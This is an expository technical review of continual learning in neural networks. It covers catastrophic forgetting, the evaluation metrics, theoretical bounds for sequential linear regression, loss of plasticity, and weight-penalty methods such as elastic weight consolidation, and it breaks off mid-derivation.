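# How continual learning methods compare as the number of tasks grows

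## Learning tasks in sequence and measuring what is retained

Continual learning means training one model on data that arrives in stages, with a distribution that changes from stage to stage. Most researchers divide the data into tasks. A task is a batch of training data with its own distribution or classes, and the model learns it before the next batch arrives. Examples include ten kinds of animal to tell apart, road scenes in a new kind of weather, or a hundred questions with their answers. During each task the model sees little or none of the earlier data, but the final test covers every task. The sequence length, T, is the number of tasks learned one after another. The earliest experiments had two tasks, and recent ones have had as many as 301.

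Training a model only on new data damages its existing abilities. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that companies therefore tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on old and new data together. A method that learned from each new batch of data without losing earlier abilities would avoid much of the cost of retraining, which is the practical motive for continual learning.

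### Why new training overwrites old knowledge

The problem dates from 1989, when McCloskey and Cohen taught a small neural network the 17 addition facts that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) and then the 17 that involve a two. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), the network's accuracy on the ones facts fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the twos, to 1% after five more trials, and to zero by trial 15. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one also forget the first, but gradually, and this contrast led McCloskey and Cohen to call the effect catastrophic.

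The cause lies in how such networks store things. A neural network keeps everything it has learned in one shared set of weights, and training changes those weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the error on the data at hand. What a continual learner ought to minimise is the error over all tasks so far, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LibContinual*, write as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_t}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

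Here D_t is the data distribution of task t, f_θ is the model with weights θ, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. During task T the learner has data only for the last term of the sum. A training step that lowers this term may raise any of the other T − 1 terms, and nothing in the training signal counteracts that increase.

The effects of many small weight changes on old tasks do not roughly cancel out, although van de Ven and colleagues recall that Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that they would. French describes "weight cliffs", places where even a short move through the space of possible weights ruins earlier learning. Designers cannot simply remove the shared weights, because sharing also lets a network generalise to inputs it has never seen.

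When a network forgets an earlier task, it usually still has enough capacity for both, since the same network learns both if it trains on them mixed together. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a language model of two million parameters on addition, digit reversal, sorting and addition modulo 1000 in turn. With ordinary training, accuracy on each earlier task collapsed. They then repeated the sequence, but before each new task they had a frozen copy of the current model generate examples of the old tasks, and they trained on these alongside the new data. Forgetting disappeared, so two million parameters had been enough for all four tasks.

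A model can run out of capacity, though. Marek and colleagues also trained two small models on Spanish text with a penalty on any change to their existing predictions. One had previously seen about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, the other 17,000. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, while the heavily trained one, already saturated, lost some English with every gain in Spanish. A missing signal about old data can therefore cause forgetting at the second task, whereas exhausted capacity causes it only once the model has a great deal to retain.

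Any remedy for forgetting has to balance stability, the ability to keep old tasks, against plasticity, the ability to learn new ones. Freezing every weight after the first task would preserve that task perfectly but prevent any further learning. Marek and colleagues doubt that this conflict is inherent. They think it depends on whether training includes a signal about old data and whether the model has spare capacity. Training on a long sequence of tasks can also reduce a network's ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity.

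### Three settings, and why new classes are the hardest

Experiments on the same sequence of tasks can differ greatly in difficulty, depending on what information the model is given at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings and illustrates one contrast between them with an agent that first learns about cats and dogs and later about cows and horses.

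- In task-incremental learning, the tester supplies the task's identity along with the input. The agent hears "this one is from the first batch" and has to choose only between cat and dog.
- In domain-incremental learning, the tester withholds the task's identity, but all tasks share one output space. An example is recognising the same objects indoors and later outdoors.
- In class-incremental learning, the tester withholds the identity and each task adds new classes. The agent has to pick among cat, dog, cow and horse.

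If X is the set of inputs, C the set of tasks and Y the set of labels within a task, the model must learn a function from X × C to Y in the task-incremental setting, from X to Y in the domain-incremental setting, and from X to C × Y in the class-incremental setting. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), an earlier statement of the scheme, listed the settings in the same order of difficulty.

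To measure the differences, van de Ven and colleagues split CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, into ten tasks of ten classes and ran it all three ways. These are some of their accuracies after the last task, in percent:

| Training | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| Weight penalty (elastic weight consolidation) | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
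| Rehearsal (100 stored images per class) | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| All data at once | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

The bottom row shows the usual upper bound, a model trained on all the data at once. It does slightly better in the class-incremental column than in the domain-incremental one, so the difficulty comes from learning the classes in sequence, not from the final classification problem. The unprotected model scores 7.7%, below the 10% it would get by classifying the last task perfectly and everything else wrongly. In this setting, a model that gets only the last of T tasks right scores 1/T, which is 1% at a hundred tasks.

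The weight penalty barely helps there because preserving old weights, however well, doesn't teach the model to distinguish classes from different tasks. Suppose a model learns to tell 0 from 1, and later 2 from 3. It gets no practice at telling 1 from 2, because the two never appear in the same task. Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental learning*, call this inter-task confusion and count it among four causes of forgetting. Two of the others, drift in the weights and drift in the network's internal activations, occur in every setting. The fourth, task-recency bias, is a tendency to assign inputs to the newest classes. Like inter-task confusion, it arises when the model isn't told which task an input belongs to. Rehearsal helps with both because stored examples let the model train on old and new classes together. In the table, rehearsal had a generous buffer, a fifth of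 the training images.

Task-incremental scores should be compared with a different baseline. When the task's identity is given, one can train a separate network for each task and forget nothing. Van de Ven and colleagues divided the same total number of parameters among ten such networks and reached 76.8%, slightly above both the weight penalty and rehearsal. Preventing forgetting is therefore not enough to show that a method is useful in this setting.

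### The accuracy matrix

The standard record of a sequential experiment is a table of accuracies, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced. After every task, the researcher tests the model on all tasks so far and writes down a row. Write a(i,j) for the accuracy on task j after the model has learned tasks 1 to i. An invented sequence of three tasks might give, in percent:

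| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 90 | | | 90.0 |
| After task 2 | 70 | 88 | | 79.0 |
| After task 3 | 55 | 72 | 91 | 72.7 |

Reading down a column shows what happens to one task as later ones arrive. The mean of row i is

$$A_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} a_{i,j}$$

Final accuracy, A_T, is the mean of the last row, which here is (55 + 72 + 91)/3 = 72.7. Some papers call it last accuracy.

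Average incremental accuracy is the mean of all the row means:

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A_i$$

The average incremental accuracy is (90 + 79 + 72.7)/3 = 80.6. *iCaRL* (2016) introduced the term and proposed a common protocol for testing class-incremental methods. If a model's accuracy declines along the way, this average is always higher than its final accuracy because it includes the early stages, when there was little to forget.

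Forgetting is the mean drop from each task's best earlier accuracy to its accuracy at the end. The last task does not count, since nothing came after it:

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{j\le i\le T-1} a_{i,j} - a_{T,j}\Big)$$

Task 1 fell from 90 to 55 and task 2 from 88 to 72, so forgetting is (35 + 16)/2 = 25.5 percentage points.

The definition of forgetting follows *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018). Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had used a similar measure, backward transfer, which compares a task's final accuracy with its accuracy just after it was learned and ignores any peak in between. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, a task's accuracy runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, so backward transfer is −0.2 and forgetting is 0.3. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026)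 includes the final accuracy when finding the peak, so its forgetting measure can never be negative. Chaudhry and colleagues' measure is negative if a task ends with higher accuracy than it ever had before.

Low forgetting alone says little. A model that learned nothing after task 1 would have nothing to forget from the later tasks. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore add intransigence, the gap on a new task between a reference model trained on all the data so far and the continual learner. A cheaper check on plasticity is the mean of the diagonal, the accuracy on each task straight after learning it. In the example this is (90 + 88 + 91)/3 = 89.7. Whenever each task is at its best when new, the three quantities fit together exactly:

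$$A_T = \text{diagonal mean} - \frac{T-1}{T}\,F$$

The numbers above give 89.7 − (2/3) × 25.5 = 72.7. With a hundred tasks the fraction is 0.99, so final accuracy is nearly equal to initial accuracy minus forgetting.

Forgetting is harder to measure in class-incremental learning because the model must choose among more classes after each task. When CIFAR-100 is split into ten tasks, a model chooses among 10 classes after the first task and 100 after the last, so its accuracy on task 1 would drop even if it had forgotten nothing. Masana and colleagues therefore rely on average accuracy, weighted by the number of classes when tasks differ in size. The weighting matters in long sequences, as the next example shows.

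### Two ways to make a sequence longer

An experimenter can increase T by splitting a fixed set of classes into smaller tasks. *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) splits 1,000 image classes into 100 tasks of ten classes or 200 tasks of five. It also uses a first task of 100 classes followed by either 150 tasks of six or 300 tasks of three. With 300 later tasks, the first task contains a tenth of all classes but would count for only 1/301 of an unweighted mean over tasks.

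The other way to lengthen a sequence is to add new material. Zhang and colleagues built three streams of 100 tasks for a language model. In two of them, each task has 100 question-and-answer pairs that appear in no other task, so the model must remember 1,000 pairs after ten tasks and 10,000 after a hundred. The third stream has 50 pairs per task.

These procedures test different things. With cutting, the final test is the same whatever T is, but a larger T means more rounds of training, each of which can disturb earlier learning, and it changes how many pairs of classes share a task. Of all possible pairs among 1,000 classes, 9.9% share a task if there are ten equal tasks, 0.9% if there are 100, and 0.4% if there are 200. Every other pair is open to inter-task confusion. In the 301-task arrangement, 1.2% of pairs share a task because the first task is large, so fewer pairs are open to confusion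 than with 200 equal tasks. With adding, the final test grows with the sequence, and the model may run short of capacity as well as undergo more updates.

The same method can therefore decline for different reasons in the two kinds of test. For example, if a rehearsal method has a fixed buffer of 5,000 examples and the experimenter splits the same 1,000 classes into more tasks, each class still ends up with five stored examples. If the longer sequence adds new classes instead, the number stored per class shrinks.

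### Backbones, adapters and the families of remedy

Most recent methods start from a large pretrained network, the backbone, and often keep it frozen. Li and colleagues describe the shift as one from learning features from scratch to adapting features the network already has. In LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, the frozen weight matrix W₀ gains a trainable correction:

$$W = W_0 + \rho BA$$

A has r rows and as many columns as W₀, B has r columns and as many rows as W₀, and ρ is a fixed scaling factor. The rank r is small. A rank-8 correction to a 768 by 768 matrix has 12,288 entries, compared with 589,824 in the matrix itself. An adapter is any small trainable module added to a frozen backbone, and many papers also use the word for a trained LoRA pair. Small corrections take little storage, but their size alone does not prevent forgetting. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a language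 model on mathematical text, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more.

The main families of continual learning methods face different problems as the number of tasks T grows. Weight penalties discourage changes to weights that mattered to earlier tasks, and the importance scores accumulate until few weights remain free to change. Orthogonal low-rank updates confine each task's LoRA correction to directions orthogonal to those of earlier tasks, and a weight matrix has a limited number of directions. Methods that use separate parameters, including mixtures of experts in which a router chooses among parallel modules for each input, tend to need more modules as tasks arrive. Choosing the right module is also difficult, and most of the early methods needed to know the task at test time, according to *A continual learning survey* (De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues, 2019). Rehearsal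 trains on stored or generated examples of earlier tasks alongside the current one, and a buffer of M examples leaves M/T for each task. Prompt pools hold small learned input vectors, each with a key, from which a frozen model picks some for every input. As the sequence grows, either more tasks share each prompt, or the pool grows and the model has more keys to tell apart.

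## What happens without protection as tasks accumulate

Every family of continual learning methods modifies the same basic procedure, which is to train on one task until the model fits it and then carry the weights over to the next. Researchers call this plain sequential training, or fine-tuning, and use it as the baseline. Over a long sequence, a model trained this way may lose performance on earlier tasks, and it may also become worse at learning new ones.

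### Learning a task as a projection

The theory of plain sequential training is most complete for linear regression, where a model predicts with a weighted sum of its inputs. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) analyses a model with d weights. Each task has fewer than d independent examples, so infinitely many settings of the weights fit it perfectly. These settings form the task's solution set. The analysis assumes that at least one setting, w\*, solves every task. The researchers have in mind something like a pedestrian detector for cars that is trained in one country at a time, where a single detector could in principle work everywhere.

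Gradient descent, run to convergence on task t, stops at the point of the solution set nearest to where it started. If X_t holds the task's inputs and y_t its labels, the new weights are

$$w_t=\arg\min_{w}\ \|w-w_{t-1}\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad X_t w=y_t$$

Measured from w\*, this move is a projection:

$$w_t-w^*=P_t\,(w_{t-1}-w^*),\qquad P_t=I-X_t^{+}X_t$$

Here X_t⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X_t, and the projection P_t keeps only the directions that task t's data leave undetermined. After T tasks, the difference from w\* is P_T···P_1 applied to the initial difference.

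A model with two weights and two tasks of one example each illustrates this. The possible weights form a plane, each task's solution set is a straight line in it, and the lines cross at the joint solution, w\*. Suppose they cross at 45 degrees, and the model has just learned task 1 and sits on line 1 at distance 1 from w\*. Learning task 2 moves it to the nearest point on line 2. That point is 0.71 from w\*, so the model is closer to the joint solution, but it is now 0.5 away from line 1. If the inputs have length one, the squared error on task 1 has risen from zero to 0.25.

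If the model now returns to task 1, it lands 0.5 from the crossing, and its error on task 2 is 0.125. Each further switch halves the error on the task it has just left. For lines at an angle θ, the error on the other task after T rounds of training, counting the first round on task 1, is

$$(\cos^2\theta)^{T-1}\,\sin^2\theta$$

After one move away from task 1, the error is largest when the lines are at 45 degrees. Two lines at 10 degrees give an error of 0.029, but similar tasks recover more slowly. After 20 rounds the 10-degree pair still has an error of 0.017, while the 45-degree pair is below one millionth. Parallel and perpendicular lines produce no forgetting. Evron and colleagues prove that, for solution sets of any dimension, learning a second task leaves the first intact, whatever the labels, exactly when every principal angle between the two sets (the generalisation of θ) is 0 or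 90 degrees.

### Worst-case, cyclic and random orders

With more than two tasks, their order matters as much as their number. In the bounds below, T is the number of training rounds, including repeats, and M is the number of distinct tasks. Forgetting is the mean squared error on the tasks seen so far, since the model had zero error on each task just after learning it. It cannot exceed 1 when the data and w\* are scaled to size one.

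If each task appears once and an adversary chooses the tasks, forgetting approaches its maximum of 1 as the number of tasks T grows, with a shortfall of at most order 1/√T. The construction makes consecutive tasks very similar, so each projection barely moves the model towards w\*. Most tasks are also close to the first one and nearly perpendicular to the last, so the final weights are wrong for almost all of them.

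Cycling through the same tasks removes this danger, though perhaps slowly. For M ≥ 3 tasks and more than M² rounds, Evron and colleagues show that

$$\frac{M^2}{24\,e\,T}\ \le\ \text{worst-case forgetting}\ \le\ \min\left\{\frac{M^2}{\sqrt{T}},\ \frac{M^2(d-r_{\max})}{2T}\right\}$$

where r_max is the largest number of independent examples in any task. The first upper bound does not depend on the size of the model, but with ten tasks it drops below 1 only after 10,000 rounds. How far the tasks overlap makes a large difference. For tasks of a single example, Yu and Diakonikolas (2026), in *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method*, replace the crude dependence on M with the correlations between the examples. If S is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between all pairs, and r is the number of independent examples, their result implies forgetting of at most (r − 1)S/T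 for unit-length inputs. When all examples are parallel or all are perpendicular, a single cycle is enough. Their bounds also explain why a cycle can beat a random order when the examples are only weakly correlated.

In a random order, each round draws one of the M tasks with equal probability. Evron and colleagues' original bound for this case was 9(d − r̄)/T, where d is the number of weights in the model, r̄ is the average number of independent examples per task, and T is the number of rounds. The bound no longer depends on M, but it grows with the model's size. For a model with a million weights and small tasks, it guarantees nothing until about nine million rounds.

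Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, removed that dependence by showing that fitting an entire task is equivalent to one step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on a modified objective. A random sequence of tasks therefore amounts to ordinary training on the joint problem, with each task in the role of a single example. Researchers could then bring in the theory of SGD's last iterate, the weights at the moment training stops, and the bound improved quickly:

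| Work | Random-order bound, up to constants | Value at T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Evron and colleagues, 2025 | 1/T^(1/4) | 0.32 |
| Attia and colleagues, 2025 | 1/√T | 0.10 |
| Dereziński and Dong, 2026 (single-example tasks) | 1/T | 0.01 |
| Schliserman and Koren, 2026 (tasks of any size) | 1/T | 0.01 |

The second row comes from *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Attia, Schliserman and colleagues, 2025). *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) describes how ChatGPT Pro proved the 1/T rate after Gemini Deep Think had suggested a connection to functional analysis. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) gives a simpler proof that covers more step sizes. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (Levinstein,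 Attia and colleagues, 2025) shows that no algorithm can beat 1/T in the worst case under random ordering, because some tasks may not have appeared yet. That paper had already reached the same rate with a weight penalty that strengthens over the sequence.

The 2025 analysis by Evron and colleagues found that forgetting shrinks as the sequence grows even when each task appears exactly once, in random order. A carefully designed order may do better than a random one. In experiments by Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues, in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, always moving to the most dissimilar task lowered the average loss faster than a random order did.

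These guarantees seem hard to reconcile with the 7.7% that an unprotected model scored after ten class-incremental tasks on CIFAR-100. Part of the explanation is a factor the table omits, ‖w\*‖²R², where R measures the scale of the data. This factor can stay constant if a longer sequence only divides the same data into more tasks, but if each new task places its own requirements on the weights, ‖w\*‖² can grow with T and cancel the improvement. The bounds also concern squared error, and a small average error can still change which class gets the highest score.

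### Recurring tasks in deep networks

Linear theory predicts that plain training accumulates knowledge when tasks return. Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2023) tested this on deep networks in *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting and Knowledge Accumulation*. They built long sequences of tasks, each containing a random subset of a fixed set of classes, so that any class disappears for a while and later comes back. They trained with ordinary gradient-based methods and no protection. The networks still forgot after each task, but their accuracy on all classes rose over the whole sequence.

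The two-line picture suggests that this happens because each return to a line starts nearer the crossing, leaving less to relearn. Most class-incremental tests never bring a class back, which makes them harder for plain training than a stream with natural repetition. But the returning data partly serve as rehearsal, so the result is weak evidence about streams in which every task is new.

### Neural networks that see each task once

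For a network with a hidden layer, Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, derived explicit bounds on forgetting. Each task asks the network to separate two classes that no straight boundary can divide. One class forms clusters around a point and its mirror image, and the other does the same around a perpendicular pair of points. The cluster centres of different tasks are also perpendicular. With T tasks, n examples per task, m hidden units, s training steps per task, input dimension d and learning rate η, the rise in training loss on earlier tasks is at most of order

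$$\eta s\,\frac{\sqrt{T}}{d\sqrt{n}}\;+\;\eta s\,\frac{\sqrt{T}}{d^{2}\,\mathrm{polylog}(d)}\;+\;\eta^{2}s^{2}\,\frac{T^{2}}{\sqrt{m}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. All three terms grow with the number of tasks and with the length of training on each. More examples shrink only the first term, and more hidden units shrink only the last, so neither is enough alone.

In the linear model, perpendicular tasks cause no forgetting. Here only the centres are perpendicular, and the noisy examples around them overlap slightly, so later tasks can disturb earlier ones. A larger sample averages out some of that noise. In the researchers' experiments, adding data to later tasks greatly reduced the forgetting of earlier tasks and sometimes eliminated it.

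Taheri and colleagues show that forgetting vanishes if n grows as d²T, m as d⁸T⁴ and s as d². Going from 10 to 100 tasks would then require ten times as many examples per task and 10,000 times as many hidden units. These conditions are sufficient but have not been shown to be necessary. They are also far from practical, since even ten inputs and ten tasks would require about 10¹² hidden units, ignoring constants. Taheri and colleagues also assume that T grows very slowly with d and that the weights stay close to their starting values. The second assumption helps explain why some earlier experiments found that wider networks always forget less, while others found that the advantage disappears after training to convergence. The theory supports a benefit from width when training stops early.

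Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, studied online learning, in which the model sees every example once. They measure forgetting by how far the weights move from each earlier task's optimum. For strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with a minimum curvature μ), their bound depends on a factor q = 4(1 − γμ)ⁿ, where γ is the learning rate and n the number of examples per task. When q is below 1, the gap between the optima of task i and a later task j enters with weight

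$$(q+2)\,q^{\,T-j}$$

At q = 0.5, the last task has weight 2.5, the one before it 1.25, and the one before that 0.625. The most recent tasks dominate, and the bound stays finite however long the sequence becomes, provided the gaps stay bounded. When q exceeds 1, the bound contains powers of q up to q^T. At q = 1.1, q^T is about 2.6 after ten tasks and 13,800 after a hundred, which makes the bound useless. The factor 4 comes from the method of proof, so a large q does not mean that the model is diverging.

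The same factor determines which task order tightens the bound. When it is below 1, similar tasks should be far apart in the sequence, and when it is above 1, they should be close together. Making two tasks less similar never lowers the bound, so the bound cannot reproduce the two-line example, where intermediate similarity is most harmful. In the image-task experiments of Cao and colleagues, accuracy was higher when there was less data per task. This need not contradict Taheri and colleagues, because in a single pass every extra example is also an extra training step.

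### What perfect retention would require

*Optimal Continual Learning Has Perfect Memory and Is NP-Hard* (Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe, 2020) examines what a learner needs in order never to forget. It represents each task by the set of parameter settings that meet some standard on it, such as an error below 5%. After each task, an optimal continual learner's parameters must lie in the intersection of the sets for all tasks so far.

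Knoblauch and colleagues showed that finding a point in the intersection of arbitrary sets is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. They also showed that the learner must store enough to reconstruct the intersection, a requirement they call perfect memory. If two task histories leave different intersections but the learner stores the same summary for both, some future task will be compatible with only one of the intersections, and the learner cannot respond correctly in both cases. Knoblauch and colleagues use the perfect memory requirement to explain why methods that store past examples tend to outperform weight penalties.

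The theorem concerns exact success on the hardest possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out an efficient method that forgets a little. In the linear model, the intersection is the solution set of at most d independent equations. Storing them takes about d² numbers however many tasks arrive, and finding a solution takes only ordinary linear algebra. Training neural networks is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet gradient descent usually works. For practical methods, the useful part of the result is the memory requirement. Once past tasks impose enough separate constraints, a fixed-size summary must discard something, and the families of remedy differ largely in what they discard.

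### Losing the ability to learn

Loss of plasticity is a decline in how well or how quickly a model learns its newest task. It is distinct from forgetting, since a model can forget every old task and still learn new ones as quickly as before.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed this effect at scale in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*). They trained a network on a sequence of thousands of tasks, each of which was to tell apart a different pair of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, roughly what a network without nonlinear units achieves. Each score was measured on the task the network had just learned, so forgetting cannot explain the fall. The decline appeared across many architectures and training settings. Penalising large weights reduced it, and continually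 resetting a small fraction of little-used units prevented it.

Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2026), in *MEAL*, looked for the same effect in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Their benchmark is based on Overcooked, a game in which agents cooperate to cook and deliver soup, and each task is a new kitchen. They trained agents on a sequence of ten kitchens, then repeated the whole sequence. They measured the share of inactive units in the network and the learning-curve loss, which tracks the drop in the agents' capacity to learn and is zero for a single pass.

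| Passes through the ten tasks | Rounds of training | Inactive units | Learning-curve loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40.8% | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 42.8% | 0.166 |
| 10 | 100 | 50.9% | 0.201 |

Most of the learning-curve loss appeared by the third pass, when the share of inactive units had barely changed. That share rose by about one percentage point per pass throughout, while the rise in learning-curve loss between the third and tenth passes was within the margin of error. The share of inactive units is therefore a poor proxy for the ability to learn. Repetition can also help a model accumulate knowledge, as in the experiments of Lesort and colleagues, even as it makes each new round of learning less effective.

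Plain fine-tuning in the same benchmark suffered from both problems. On the easiest kitchens, the agents' average final score was 0.05, where 1 is the best a single agent could achieve. They also learned new kitchens more slowly than agents starting from scratch, although this could reflect interference from earlier learning as well as lost plasticity. Tomilin and colleagues found a smaller loss of plasticity than earlier studies had, despite training for ten billion game steps. They suspect that the separate output layer for each task helped by preventing interference between tasks in that layer.

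## Penalising changes to important weights

Weight penalties summarise all earlier tasks in two numbers per weight: its value when earlier training ended, and a score for how much the earlier tasks depended on it. While the model learns a new task, an extra term in the loss penalises moving a weight away from its old value, and the penalty is larger for weights with higher scores. The rest of the training stays the same.

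### From Bayes' rule to a quadratic penalty

The best-known method of this kind is elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived it from Bayes' rule. Training a network amounts to searching for the most probable weights θ given the data. If the data consist of two independent parts, D_A from task A and D_B from task B, then

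$$\log p(\theta\mid D_A,D_B)=\log p(D_B\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid D_A)-\log p(D_B)$$

The first term on the right is the negative of the loss on task B, and the last does not depend on the weights. All the information the learner needs about task A is therefore in the middle term, the probability of the weights given A's data.

For a real network that distribution is far too complicated to store. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian centred on c, the weights at the end of task A, and treat every weight as independent of the others. The logarithm of a Gaussian is a quadratic, so the loss for task B becomes

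$$L(\theta)=L_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-c_i)^2$$

The penalty pulls each weight toward its old value like a spring, with F_i setting the stiffness. The strength λ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one. Researchers tune λ, and its values in the studies below range from 5 to 10¹¹, partly because the scale of F depends on how the code averages over examples.

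F_i is the diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix for weight i. To estimate it, one takes a training input, draws a label from the model's own predictions, squares the slope of that label's log-probability with respect to the weight, and averages the result over many inputs. Near a minimum, F_i equals the curvature of the loss, so a high value means that a small change to the weight would raise the loss a lot. The estimate takes about as much computation as training on a few hundred or a few thousand examples, according to *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025). As a shortcut, most code uses the true labels, which gives the "empirical" Fisher. *Fishers for Free?* also reports that the running average of squared gradients kept by Adam, a common training algorithm, performs about as well with no extra computation.

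The diagonal approximation ignores how weights work together. Levinstein and colleagues point out that in linear regression, a penalty with the full matrix would preserve every past task perfectly, but for d weights it can need on the order of d² stored numbers. For a million weights that is a trillion numbers, against a million for the diagonal. The importance scores are also noisy. Peire, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Affect and Effect*, note that the average squared gradient is the squared mean of the gradient plus its variance, so a weight can look important only because its gradient varies a lot.

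Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared EWC with a penalty that restricts every weight equally, using tasks that each shuffle the pixels of handwritten digits in a different fixed way. The uniform penalty reduced forgetting of the first task but restricted the weights too much for the network to learn the second, while EWC reduced forgetting and still let the network learn the second task. They also trained agents on ten Atari games, returning to each game several times, and scored each game from 0 (random play) to 1 (human level). With plain training, the total score over all ten games stayed below 1. Agents with EWC learned several games but did not match ten separately trained networks.

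One of their checks suggests that this is because EWC leaves some weights that the old task needs too free to change. They added noise to a trained agent's weights, only in directions that the Fisher scores marked as irrelevant. The agent's play should not have changed, but it suffered as much as it did from noise that merely avoided the most important weights. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, was less favourable to EWC than the original. Over ten shuffled-digit tasks, EWC clearly improved accuracy only on the first task, and the team could not reach the accuracy that the 2016 paper reports.

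### Adding up importance across tasks

When a third task arrives, EWC can add a second penalty, centred on the weights as they were after task B. Storing the penalties separately takes two numbers per weight for every task, or 200 per weight after 100 tasks. The penalties are quadratic, and so is their sum, so an implementation can merge them and keep memory constant, but the total stiffness still grows with every task.

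Online EWC keeps a single penalty, centred on the latest weights c_t, and lets old importance decay:

$$\tilde F_t=\gamma\,\tilde F_{t-1}+F_t,\qquad L(\theta)=L_{t+1}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\tilde F_{t,i}\,(\theta_i-c_{t,i})^2$$

The decay factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and is commonly 0.9. Some researchers use the weighted average γF̃ + (1 − γ)F instead. With γ = 0.9, its stiffness settles at a tenth of the other version's, so a penalty strength copied from one implementation to the other would be wrong by a factor of ten.

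Synaptic Intelligence measures importance during training, without a separate pass over the data at the end. At every training step, it credits each weight with its share of the fall in the loss, which is approximately the gradient times the change in the weight, with the sign reversed. If ω_i is the total credit over a task and Δ_i the total distance the weight moved, then

$$\Omega_i=\sum_{\text{tasks}}\frac{\omega_i}{\Delta_i^2+\xi}$$

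where ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a weight moved by 0.5 and earned credit for a fall of 0.1 in the loss. Its importance is 0.1/0.25 = 0.4, and moving it all the way back would incur a penalty of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 at strength 1, exactly the gain it had brought. Memory Aware Synapses, a related method, scores a weight by how strongly the network's output responds to it, which requires no labels. Both methods usually sum importance over all tasks, so they stiffen with sequence length just as EWC does.

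### A single weight over a hundred tasks

A model with one weight shows how quickly this happens. Let task t have the loss ½(θ − b_t)², where b_t is the value that suits it best. Every task has importance 1, the penalty strength is 1, and the penalty is centred on the latest weight. After t tasks, learning the next one means minimising

$$\tfrac12(\theta-b_{t+1})^2+\tfrac{t}{2}(\theta-\theta_t)^2$$

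The solution lies 1/(t+1) of the way from θ_t to b_{t+1}. With a decay of 0.9, the accumulated importance levels off at 10 instead of growing without limit, so this fraction levels off at 1/11.

| Tasks learned | Next step, no decay | Next step, decay 0.9 | First task's share of the weight, no decay | First task's share, decay 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9% | 13% | 10% | 7.5% |
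| 100 | 1% | 9% | 1% | 0.001% |

Without decay, the weight always equals the plain average of b_1 to b_t, as it would after training on all the tasks at once, so the tiny steps are correct here. A network has many weights and might have solved the new task with a different combination of them, but after enough tasks the penalty makes them all hard to change. With decay, a task's influence halves about every seven tasks, and the latest 20 tasks account for about 85% of the weight's value.

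Centring the penalty on the latest weights also matters. If each task instead keeps its own penalty, centred on the weights at the end of that task, the result after three tasks is 50% b_1, 17% b_2 and 33% b_3. The weights after task 2 are already a compromise between tasks 1 and 2, so the separate penalties count task 1 twice.

Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026), in *NORACL*, derived the same decline for a small network. Each of their tasks is to associate one random pattern with a binary label. The network has M hidden units with fixed random inputs, and EWC protects the trainable output weights. Each task adds importance 1/M to every weight, so after t tasks the stiffness is t/M. Solving for the new weights shows that the network corrects only a fraction

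$$\frac{1}{1+t/M}=\frac{M}{M+t}$$

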